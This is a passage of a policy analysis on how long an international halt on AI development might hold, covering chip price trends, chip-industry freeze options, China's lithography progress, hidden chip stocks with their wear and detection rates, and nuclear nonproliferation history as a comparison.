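Performance per dollar has grown more slowly over the long run, doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s (32 per cent a year), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The 24 chips behind the higher figure include no gaming cards, so a small actor who buys consumer hardware may see a different rate.

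Most of the recent gain in price-performance came from one new generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell. Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The price of the older H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, its computing power per dollar rose by about 8 per cent a year. That rate is a rough guide to h when no new chips arrive, although strong demand in those years gave sellers little reason to cut prices.

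Chips have also become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI gives one estimate of about 40 per cent a year and another of a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29 per cent a year. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips is closer to the lower estimate. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32 per cent a year.

### What produced the gains

When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it found that the number of operations a chip performs each second has grown by around 20 per cent a year. Growth is faster, at 36 per cent a year, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes this growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

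Less precise arithmetic has also made chips faster. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Over a decade, that adds 15 to 23 per cent a year, enough to explain most of the difference between Rahman's 36 per cent and the 60 per cent annual growth in overall performance per chip that Epoch AI finds. Little of this gain is left, because 4-bit numbers can hardly get any shorter. Transistors are also approaching physical limits, since chipmakers now work close to the scale of individual atoms. Some of the past growth in h would therefore probably have ended even without a freeze.

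In late 2025, a dollar spent on the GB200, a Blackwell model, bought 76 per cent more computing power than a dollar spent on an H100. TSMC makes Blackwell chips with a process called 4NP, a close relative of the one it used for the H100, so the gain did not come from smaller transistors.

Much of that improvement seems to have come from a cut in Nvidia's profit margin. A B200, the chip inside the GB200, sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, it must do about 2.4 times as much work as a $26,000 H100 to be 76 per cent better value. Tom's Hardware reports an analyst's estimates that an H100 costs around $3,100 to make and a B200 around $6,000. The B200 therefore does only about 22 per cent more work per dollar of production cost, or 11 per cent more per year over the two years between the chips. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that better designs on an unchanged process would improve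 chips much more slowly than recent prices imply.

A freeze aimed only at the most advanced logic processes would also leave out most of the cost of an AI chip's components. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, made up about 13 per cent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52 to 63 per cent in under two years, and packaging, which joins the dies to the memory, accounted for another 15 per cent. Denser logic matters more than its share of spending suggests, because it lets the same package do more computation. But the finished chip would still get cheaper if memory and packaging did.

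### From the selling price to the cost of production

Even with no technical progress at all, AI chips could become much cheaper, because they sell for several times what they cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
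| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

If the price fell from $35,000 to $6,400, a dollar would buy 5.5 times as much computing power, equivalent to more than four years of growth at 49 per cent a year. Across the reported range of prices, the increase would be 4.7 to 6.3 times.

Few buyers would get all of this. Nvidia mostly sells complete servers and racks, probably at lower margins than on chips alone, and its overall margin of about 73 per cent means its prices average only 3.7 times its costs. The $6,400 also leaves out research, software and networking. Nvidia has spent more than $10 billion designing its modern chips, or about $2,000 for each of the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI assumes. In a freeze, however, that money would already be spent, and nobody would have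 to fund the next design.

Electricity costs are harder to avoid. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for four years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. This adds a tenth to the cost of a $35,000 chip but more than half to that of a $6,400 one. Including electricity reduces the gain from cheaper chips from 5.5-fold to 3.9-fold, and without more efficient chips it cannot grow much further.

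Production could still get cheaper. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 60 per cent of logic dies work, and it assumes that 65 to 95 per cent of packages work. Raising both yields to the top of its ranges would cut the total production cost by around 15 per cent. Its cost estimate for the logic dies is based on a price of $17,000 per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes them. TSMC could charge less once it had recovered the cost of its plants, and memory makers could charge less if the present shortage ended.

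Whether prices would fall depends on competition, which a freeze might weaken. A rival that could not introduce a better chip would be less likely to take customers from Nvidia. But in Epoch AI's figures, Google already gets 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar from its own TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, largely because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which could push prices down without a new generation of chips.

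### Four kinds of freeze

The mildest freeze would ban new generations but keep current chips in production. Yields would rise, and prices could fall towards production cost. Performance could also improve if the rule allowed new designs, since chips like Blackwell show that designers can make better chips using the same manufacturing process. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft should prevent most of this.

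Factories could also keep making the same chips. That would affect h for a small actor only through the price, but it would give states more chips to hide and leave more hardware to seize if the agreement collapsed.

A cap on production would limit the number of chips as well as their quality, and Davidson's proposal to ban new chip factories is close to this. The cap would have to be well below today's output to stop the stock from growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that growth rate, all the computing power ever sold equals about 13 months of sales at the present pace, so a cap at that pace would let the world's stock double in little over a year.

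Prices would probably rise under a strict cap. When limited packaging capacity restricted the supply of H100s, Nvidia's partners sold them for $30,000 to $40,000 each, or 10 to 13 times one analyst's estimate of the production cost. Such prices normally lead companies to build new factories, which can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years (Fortune, 2026), but the cap would forbid this.

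The halt might weaken demand at the same time, because companies would no longer need chips to train larger models. Switching most of the chips now used for research to running existing models could keep prices down for a while.

A cap on AI chips alone could also make other hardware cheaper. AI chips share production lines and memory suppliers with consumer electronics, and demand for AI chips raised the price of memory for smartphones, cars and game consoles in 2025. Making fewer AI chips would free some of that capacity, so small actors who used gaming cards might pay less for them than before the halt.

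Closing the leading-edge plants while older ones continued would make computation more expensive. The A100, which TSMC made on an older 7 nm process, gives a rough idea of the increase. In late 2023, a dollar spent on A100s bought about 80 per cent as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s. The A100 was 3.6 times as expensive per unit of computing power as the GB300 of late 2025.

Limiting chipmakers to an even older process would raise the cost of computing further. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which TSMC made at 16 nm. But both comparisons exaggerate the effect of the process, because the older chips also have older designs. The V100, which Nvidia introduced only a year after the P100 on nearly the same process, could do about six times as many 16-bit operations a second because it had circuits built for AI arithmetic. A designer limited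 to old factories could still use such circuits, along with many later design improvements.

Factories without the newest machines can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, describes this as far more expensive and inefficient.

A state could afford that. Huawei, which American export controls cut off from TSMC, has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to the research listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is around 100,000 H100-equivalents. On MIRI's hardware settings, the data centre would perform the illustrative 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks. Older plants would therefore need supervision too.

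The most drastic option is to dismantle the whole chip supply chain. One online commenter on Plan S proposed ending production of advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and then shutting down the existing machines. The stock of fast chips would shrink as chips failed, and governments could buy back others. The commenter thought this would return computing to roughly its 2005 level, although data storage and fibre-optic networks would be unaffected. Dismantling the supply chain would take years or large payments to companies, and would be much harder politically than stopping AI alone because it would affect every kind of computer.

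The table applies these cases to an actor who can afford 16 H100s when the halt begins and faces an initial 500-fold gap. In the last column, the halt slows algorithmic progress by a factor of five. The price increases for a capped industry and a dismantled one are illustrations, not forecasts.

| State of the chip industry | What a dollar buys | Holding time at a = 3 | Holding time with research five times slower |
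|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 49% more each year | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| New designs on current processes | 11% more each year | 5.2 years | 19 years |
| No new generations, prices fall to production cost | 5.5 times as much, once | 4.1 years | 21 years |
| No new generations, prices unchanged | The same | 5.7 years | 28 years |
| Production capped, prices double | Half as much | 6.3 years | 31 years |
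| Only 7 nm and older plants, with A100-era designs | 3.6 times less | 6.8 years | 34 years |
| Industry dismantled, prices rise tenfold | 10 times less | 7.8 years | 39 years |

When algorithmic progress is fast, a freeze hardly helps if chip prices then fall to production cost, because the fall helps small actors about as much as four years of new chips would have. No version of the freeze adds even four years to the holding time at that rate of progress. When algorithmic progress is slow, even the mildest freeze at least doubles the holding time, and whether there is a freeze matters more than how drastic it is.

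### The time to rebuild

Dismantling would also give other governments time to react if a state broke away. Scher and colleagues give no calculation for their estimate that rebuilding might take "a decade or more".

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts the time to design a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer, though a country rebuilding its chip industry could reuse an old design. Building a chip factory takes several years, and building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two. A country that still had the manufacturing equipment might therefore need only around five years to rebuild.

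Without the equipment, it would take much longer. The hardest machines to replace come from the Dutch company ASML. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest features, and each has more than 100,000 components. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, focus the light through a thin layer of water and can make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning.

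AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate how long China will need to make its own DUV and EUV machines. One method measures the time from the start of an industry's effort to commercial production. For EUV, this took 23 years, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5 nm production in 2020. China's serious effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on the definition, so at the same pace it would reach commercial production in 2038 or 2044.

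The other method estimates China's timeline from ASML's. China's best machine, an EUV prototype from 2025, resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Commercial 5 nm production followed 12 to 14 years after those machines, so at the same pace China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

| Large-scale commercial use in China | Counting from the start of the effort | Matching ASML's machines |
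|---|---|---|
| Domestic immersion DUV machines for 7 nm chips | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Domestic EUV machines for 5 nm chips | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

These base rates come from one company, and the AI Futures Project lists many reasons to adjust them. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can study ASML machines and have recruited former ASML staff. They also have generous state funding and increasingly capable AI. But their suppliers have less experience than ASML's had, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, which deprives domestic toolmakers of the factory testing they need.

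### China's progress under export controls

Chinese DUV development has moved faster since that forecast appeared in June 2026. In July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts the plan at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 ASML deploys in a typical year. The first machines are for testing on production lines, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy. Many critical components still come from Japan, and delays there have limited output.

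The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). This is earlier than the AI Futures Project's range, but that range is for when chipmakers will use the machines to make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale, which could come several years later. UBS compares China's present capabilities to ASML's in about 2004.

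Toolmakers' claims deserve some caution. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that the toolmaker SMEE now gets more than 90 per cent of the key components for its front-end machines within China. Yet no factory has used the 28 nm immersion machine that SMEE announced in 2023, and Chinese fabs bought only 18 per cent of their lithography equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, compared with more than 40 per cent of their etching and deposition tools. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* calls lithography the "most stubborn bottleneck".

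China is much further from EUV. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) described a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no chips by the summer of 2026. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. One Chinese light source delivers about 100 watts, a sixth of the power in ASML's production machines.

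A startup with a different light source promises to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years, and UBS is similarly sceptical. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, so commercial production between 2037 and 2044, the AI Futures Project's range, would come 18 to 25 years after the ban began.

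On this evidence, MIRI's estimate of a decade looks reasonable, and perhaps cautious, for a country that has never made such machines. But China is an imperfect test, because it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which made domestic ones less urgent, and it could get parts from older ASML machines or foreign suppliers. A country rebuilding after a worldwide shutdown would have a stronger motive but far fewer parts. The Netherlands, Japan or the United States might succeed sooner, because people there have built the machines or their main components before. That advantage would fade over a long halt as those people retired.

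Commercial production may also be the wrong standard, because a state that wanted one dangerous training run could accept costs and failure rates that would bankrupt a chipmaker. With the algorithms available when the halt began, reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years would take 8,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's cost figures imply that one wafer yields the logic dies for about 19 B200s, so that many H100-equivalents would require fewer than 200 wafers. ASML's EUV machines printed test chips for years before they were reliable enough for mass production.

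Better algorithms would further reduce the number of chips a rebuilder needs. After ten years of threefold annual progress, a single H100 would be more than enough, so the rebuilder could use a surviving chip instead of building a new chip industry. If MIRI's chip limits and research ban both worked as well as it hopes, the rebuilder would still need about 700 H100s.

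## How many chips would escape consolidation and how long they would last

A state with hidden chips would not need to rebuild a chip industry to break out of a halt. The danger would depend on how many chips inspectors had missed and how many of those still worked years later. Estimates of the missing share run from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, but they are not all shares of the same total.

### The world's stock of AI chips

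Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operating, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. A census of running data centres would have missed about a fifth of the stock, so inspectors would also need sales records. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on such records to trace chips outside the giant data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten.

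*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1). At that rate it would reach about 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (54 to 82 million across the interval) and 720 million by the start of 2029. *AI 2040* assumes only 200 million at the start of 2029, which implies 2.15-fold growth a year from the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed similar growth, 2.25-fold a year. If 3.3-fold growth continues, a state that hid a given share of the world's chips in 2029 would have 3.6 times as many as *AI 2040* implies for the same share.

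Astral Codex Ten puts most chips in data centres the size of small cities, but gives no percentage. The nearest measurement is of ownership. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership is a rough guide to location, because these companies also run smaller sites and other companies own some of the largest ones.

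The remaining 29 per cent came to nearly six million H100-equivalents. Even if the five companies declared every chip they owned, inspectors would have to find about 95 per cent of the rest to locate 98.5 per cent of the total.

### What the missing share is a share of

Astral Codex Ten uses the 98.5 per cent figure in two ways. It first describes the figure as the share of all existing chips that the AI Futures Project thinks governments could track down. It then says the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips under inspection. Out of a world stock of 200 million chips, 1.5 per cent is three million. If China had a tenth of the stock, roughly its share of the computing power sold since 2022, 1.5 per cent of its chips would be only 300,000.

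The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's compute, so the 1.5 per cent figure is close to its worst case. Its median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is half of that 1.5 per cent, and the 500,000 in the scenario's covert-project branch is a sixth of it.

| Assumption | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock, if China has a tenth |
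|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the project's interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 300,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| The covert project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| The project's median, before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 15% |

According to a reader in the AI Futures Project discussion, the scenario includes "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". If this covered hidden chips too, at most 200,000 chips would be missing. That figure is at the very bottom of the project's own interval, so near-certainty about it would be odd, and the claim probably covers only declared chips.

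The statement that a covert project would have a thirtieth of the leading companies' compute uses yet another total, 15 million chips, which is 30 times the project's 500,000 and 7.5 per cent of the scenario's world stock. That is a realistic share for one leading company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8.5 per cent of all those sold. *Compute Forecast* expected the largest two or three developers to reach a 15 to 20 per cent share. A company with 15 per cent of the scenario's chips would have 30 million, and if it used half of them for research, its research compute would again be 30 times the covert project's.

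### A check against smuggling

Smugglers have already diverted chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, or about 3 per cent of the world stock at the time. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. The rest of the estimate comes from assumptions about how much smuggling went undetected. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on alleged cases, although the two share some evidence. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, but this is very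 close to Epoch AI's own count of physical chips, so it may not be independent support.

A hidden stock of several hundred thousand chips is therefore plausible, but smuggling is a poor guide to the exact number. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so buyers had no need to hide them from their own government. Under a halt, owners would have to hide their chips from inspectors in the country. But a government that wanted to cheat would have far more resources than private smugglers.

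### What 500,000 chips could do

If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 500,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP a year. That is more than 30 times the compute used in the largest known training runs of 2025 and about 16 times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a lower efficiency, which would reduce the yearly total to about 18 times the largest known runs of 2025.

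A covert project of this size could therefore train any model of 2025 or 2026 if it knew how. If a dangerous system needed 10^28 FLOP of training compute, these chips could supply it in less than eight months. Compute would limit the project only if the system needed vastly more, such as 10^30 FLOP, which would take the chips 63 years with unchanged algorithms.

Half a million chips would probably also be enough to run a dangerous system. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the human brain's computing power, they could run one human-level AI each, provided the software was as efficient as the brain.

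The covert project would not know how to build such a system, so the speed of its research matters more than the size of its training runs. It would still have substantial compute for research. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet amounted to 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when the company had already released its first reasoning model. OpenAI also had to serve customers with those chips, whereas a covert project could use all of its chips for research. However, the comparison may overstate the project's prospects, because the remaining discoveries may need larger experiments than those of 2024.

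### How long the chips would last

The estimate that a covert project would need 14 years to do the work of the race's final year assumes that all its chips keep working. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted this, writing that GPUs "probably mostly break after about 5 years of use", and asked whether the estimate accounted for such failures.

The commenter offered no data, and the H100 can't yet settle the matter because Nvidia began shipping it in late 2022, so none has been in service for five years. IFP reports that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, but companies stop using chips for this because better ones arrive, often long before the old ones break. During a halt, a covert project would have no better chips to switch to, so it would keep the old ones running.

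The rapid growth of the chip stock also makes it hard to observe how often old chips fail. When the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 per cent of all chips ever sold are less than a year old, so a hidden stock drawn from it would start out nearly new.

Suppose that half the remaining chips fail every five years, or about 13 per cent a year, and that the project cannot replace them. Then 500,000 chips would fall to 250,000 after five years, 125,000 after ten and about 62,000 after fifteen. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, about 232,000 would be left after fifteen years.

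At either rate, large training runs would remain possible for years. If half the chips failed every five years, those left after 25 years could still match the largest runs of 2025 with a full year of computation.

The effect on research could be much larger. Under the AI Futures Project's sixfold rule, research slows by about 10 per cent a year if half the remaining chips fail every five years. However long it ran, a project using those chips would never do more research than it could have done in a little over nine years at its original speed, so a project that needed 14 years at that speed would never finish.

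The table shows, using this calculation, how long each of several hidden stocks of chips would take to do the work that a leading company with 15 million H100-equivalents does in a year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents at the start | No failures | 5% fail each year | Half fail every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 21 years | 46 years | Never |
| 500,000 | 14 years | 21 years | Never |
| 1.5 million | 6.0 years | 6.9 years | 9.7 years |
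| 3 million | 3.5 years | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |

"Never" is too strong as a forecast, because it assumes that the sixfold rule still holds when a project has less than a hundredth of a leading company's compute, that no useful methods leak from outside, and that no factory supplies replacement chips. But the table shows that wear could stop a small covert project while barely delaying a large one. The time also depends heavily on whether the hidden share is a percentage of the world's chips or of China's. Even if no chip ever fails, hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's chips instead of China's cuts the time from 21 years to three and a half.

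Wear would also matter more if algorithms improved slowly. A 13 per cent yearly loss makes *h* 0.87 in the holding-time formula. Suppose a dangerous run needs 10^30 FLOP and the project allows two years for it, which leaves an initial gap of about 32-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, wear lengthens the holding time only from 3.1 to 3.6 years. If they improve 1.3-fold a year, as MIRI hopes its restrictions could ensure, wear lengthens it from about 13 years to about 28.

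### Where the chance of detection enters

The AI Futures Project accounts for detection at two stages. Its range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent excludes diversions that the United States would clearly detect. Its estimate of whether the covert project would succeed separately includes the chance that somebody finds the project later.

Epoch AI defines the detection rate differently, as the share of diverted chips that investigators or journalists eventually learn about. It estimates this rate at between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the number of known diverted chips by this rate gives a rough total. For example, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, or three million at 10 per cent.

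The 25 per cent is Epoch AI's estimate of how much of a smuggling trade made up of many separate shipments has come to light. It is not the chance that inspectors would find a covert project, since discovering one part of such a project could expose all of it. Epoch AI notes a similar effect in smuggling, where catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments.

Estimating how long a halt would hold requires the yearly chance of detecting a covert project. If that chance is *p*, a project stays hidden for T years with probability (1 − *p*)^T. The commenter who put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at more than 70 per cent gave no time limit. If 70 per cent is the chance over 14 years, and the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance is about 8 per cent. A 14-year project would then have a 30 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If chip failures stretched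 the work to 21 years, that chance would fall to about 17 per cent.

A larger hidden stock would finish sooner but should also be easier to find. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of those 15 million at more than 10 gigawatts, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would need at least a third of a gigawatt. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, it would need 0.56 gigawatts, about as much as 440,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce this somewhat by 2029. Treating a hidden stock's size and its chance of detection as independent therefore overstates the danger from the largest stocks.

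The yearly chance might also rise. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested that untracked compute could fall over time. New leaders and staff might change their minds or leak the secret, hiding chips might become more shameful, and buy-back programmes would tempt people to sell. Intelligence agencies would have had more time to look for hidden chips.

Governments would still gain confidence slowly if they found nothing. Suppose they initially believe there is a 50 per cent chance that a covert project exists, and that they would have an 8 per cent chance each year of finding it if it did. After ten years without a discovery, they should put the chance that one exists at about 30 per cent.

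## How long nuclear and other technology controls delayed their targets

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so forecasts about covert AI projects can be checked against that record. Some states built a bomb within five years of deciding to, while others tried for decades and failed. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference technology controls caused.

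### Kennedy's forecast

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. This was partly a warning about what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed.

The actual number of nuclear powers was five or six in 1970, depending on when Israel's weapons became usable. It was at most seven in 1975, counting India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. North Korea, the tenth country to build a bomb, first tested one in 2006. By then South Africa had given up its weapons, so the world has never had ten nuclear powers at once.

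*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), the usual source for the full count, lists some 31 countries that at least explored starting a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of the paper gives 16 programmes, so the count depends on how a few doubtful cases are judged. Our World in Data (2024) extends the record to 2023 without adding an eleventh nuclear state.

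About a third of the countries that explored acquiring nuclear weapons eventually got them, as did nearly three-fifths of those that started a weapons programme.

### Seventeen programmes

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans timed each serious effort to build nuclear weapons. He counts from when a state's leaders decide to pursue the bomb until its first successful test, its first operational weapon if there was no test, or the point when the state gives up.

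| Country | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Weapon | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Weapon | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Weapon | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Weapon | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Weapon | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Weapon | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Test explosion | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapon | 18 |
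| South Africa | 1974 | Weapon | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Weapon | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided when Hymans wrote | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, taking an average of seven and a half years on these figures (Hymans says about seven). Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took 17 years on average.

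Some of the dates are debatable. Kroenig (2009) writes in *Importing the Bomb* that Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967, which would cut Israel's time from 15 years to nine. Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers the 2006 test a failure. Neither date would change the overall pattern.

Averaging only the successful programmes makes the later ones look faster than they were, so the table below counts every programme, including those that failed.

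| Programmes with a weapon within | Started before 1970 (7) | Started from 1970 (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 6 | 1 |
| 20 years | 7 | 2 |
| 30 years | 7 | 3 |

Dividing the number of successes by the total years of effort gives a success rate of about 13 per cent a year for the early programmes and just under 2 per cent for the later ones.

These durations are total times, so estimating how long controls delayed Pakistan requires knowing how long it would have taken without them. If later programmes would otherwise have taken seven or eight years, as the early ones did, something added about ten years to the average successful one. The extra time could be longer, because building a bomb should have become easier. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear programme who thought that any well-industrialised country could now do it in less than three years.

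### Bad management or good controls?

Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, explains it, because he thinks the treaty's inspections and export bans were too weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. International inspectors and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large weapons programme until the end of the Gulf War in 1991.

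A lack of money does not explain the slowdown either. On average, the countries that failed were richer when they started than the ones that succeeded. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

Hymans's explanation is that nuclear weapons projects need scientists who can control their own work. Most early programmes were in countries whose institutions kept politicians from interfering in technical decisions, while most later ones were in countries where a single leader could overrule anyone. China fits this explanation, even though it was poor and Mao Zedong interfered widely, because Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the bomb project, protected his experts. They finished three years ahead of schedule.

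Other research on Iraq and Libya supports this. In War on the Rocks, a researcher who studied both programmes from the inside describes the regimes as often chaotic. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened state institutions to stay in power, which made their states inefficient.

With only 17 cases, it is hard to separate the effect of management from that of controls. The later programmes were mostly in poorer countries with weaker institutions, and they also faced a treaty and more reluctant suppliers. The two causes can interact, because a badly run programme depends more on foreign equipment. South Africa is some evidence for Hymans's management explanation, since its programme started after the treaty took effect and still finished in five years.

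R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, is more pessimistic about controls. He studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope used in bombs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

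Kemp drew on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology had once been a barrier but slowly ceased to be one in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match.

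Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges on their own but did not build weapons. Kemp thinks such states valued their ties with the rest of the world more than a bomb they did not urgently need. He recommends that governments address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, because old technology controls "cannot possibly hold up forever".

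Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they first appear to about how easy it has become to build a nuclear bomb. Both think that running a research programme is still hard, and Kemp thinks this limited Libya and possibly Iraq. Neither believes that export controls caused most of the delay.

### What the statistical studies found

Several studies have compared large numbers of countries to test whether technology affects nuclear proliferation. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) examined separately which states start weapons programmes and which acquire weapons. They found that proliferation was more likely in countries with more of the necessary resources, such as uranium deposits, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers.

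Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied civilian nuclear help using a dataset of more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor was associated with a higher likelihood. These are correlations, and a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements.

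Kroenig studied the effect of the most sensitive nuclear help (bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that can produce it) on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The study used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes a country's chance of getting the bomb in a given year, provided it has not already done so. Sensitive help made that chance about eight times as high across all the countries, and 4.4 times as high among the 18 that had weapons programmes.

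If the second figure is right, refusing to share sensitive technology greatly delays a state that is already trying to acquire nuclear weapons. If the chance of acquiring them is the same each year, a programme that would take eight years on average with help would take 35 without it. But Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 17 times, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period he studied, and of those only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The result held when Kroenig dropped each of these three in turn.

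Industrial capacity made an even bigger difference. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 30 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar countries that did not meet both conditions.

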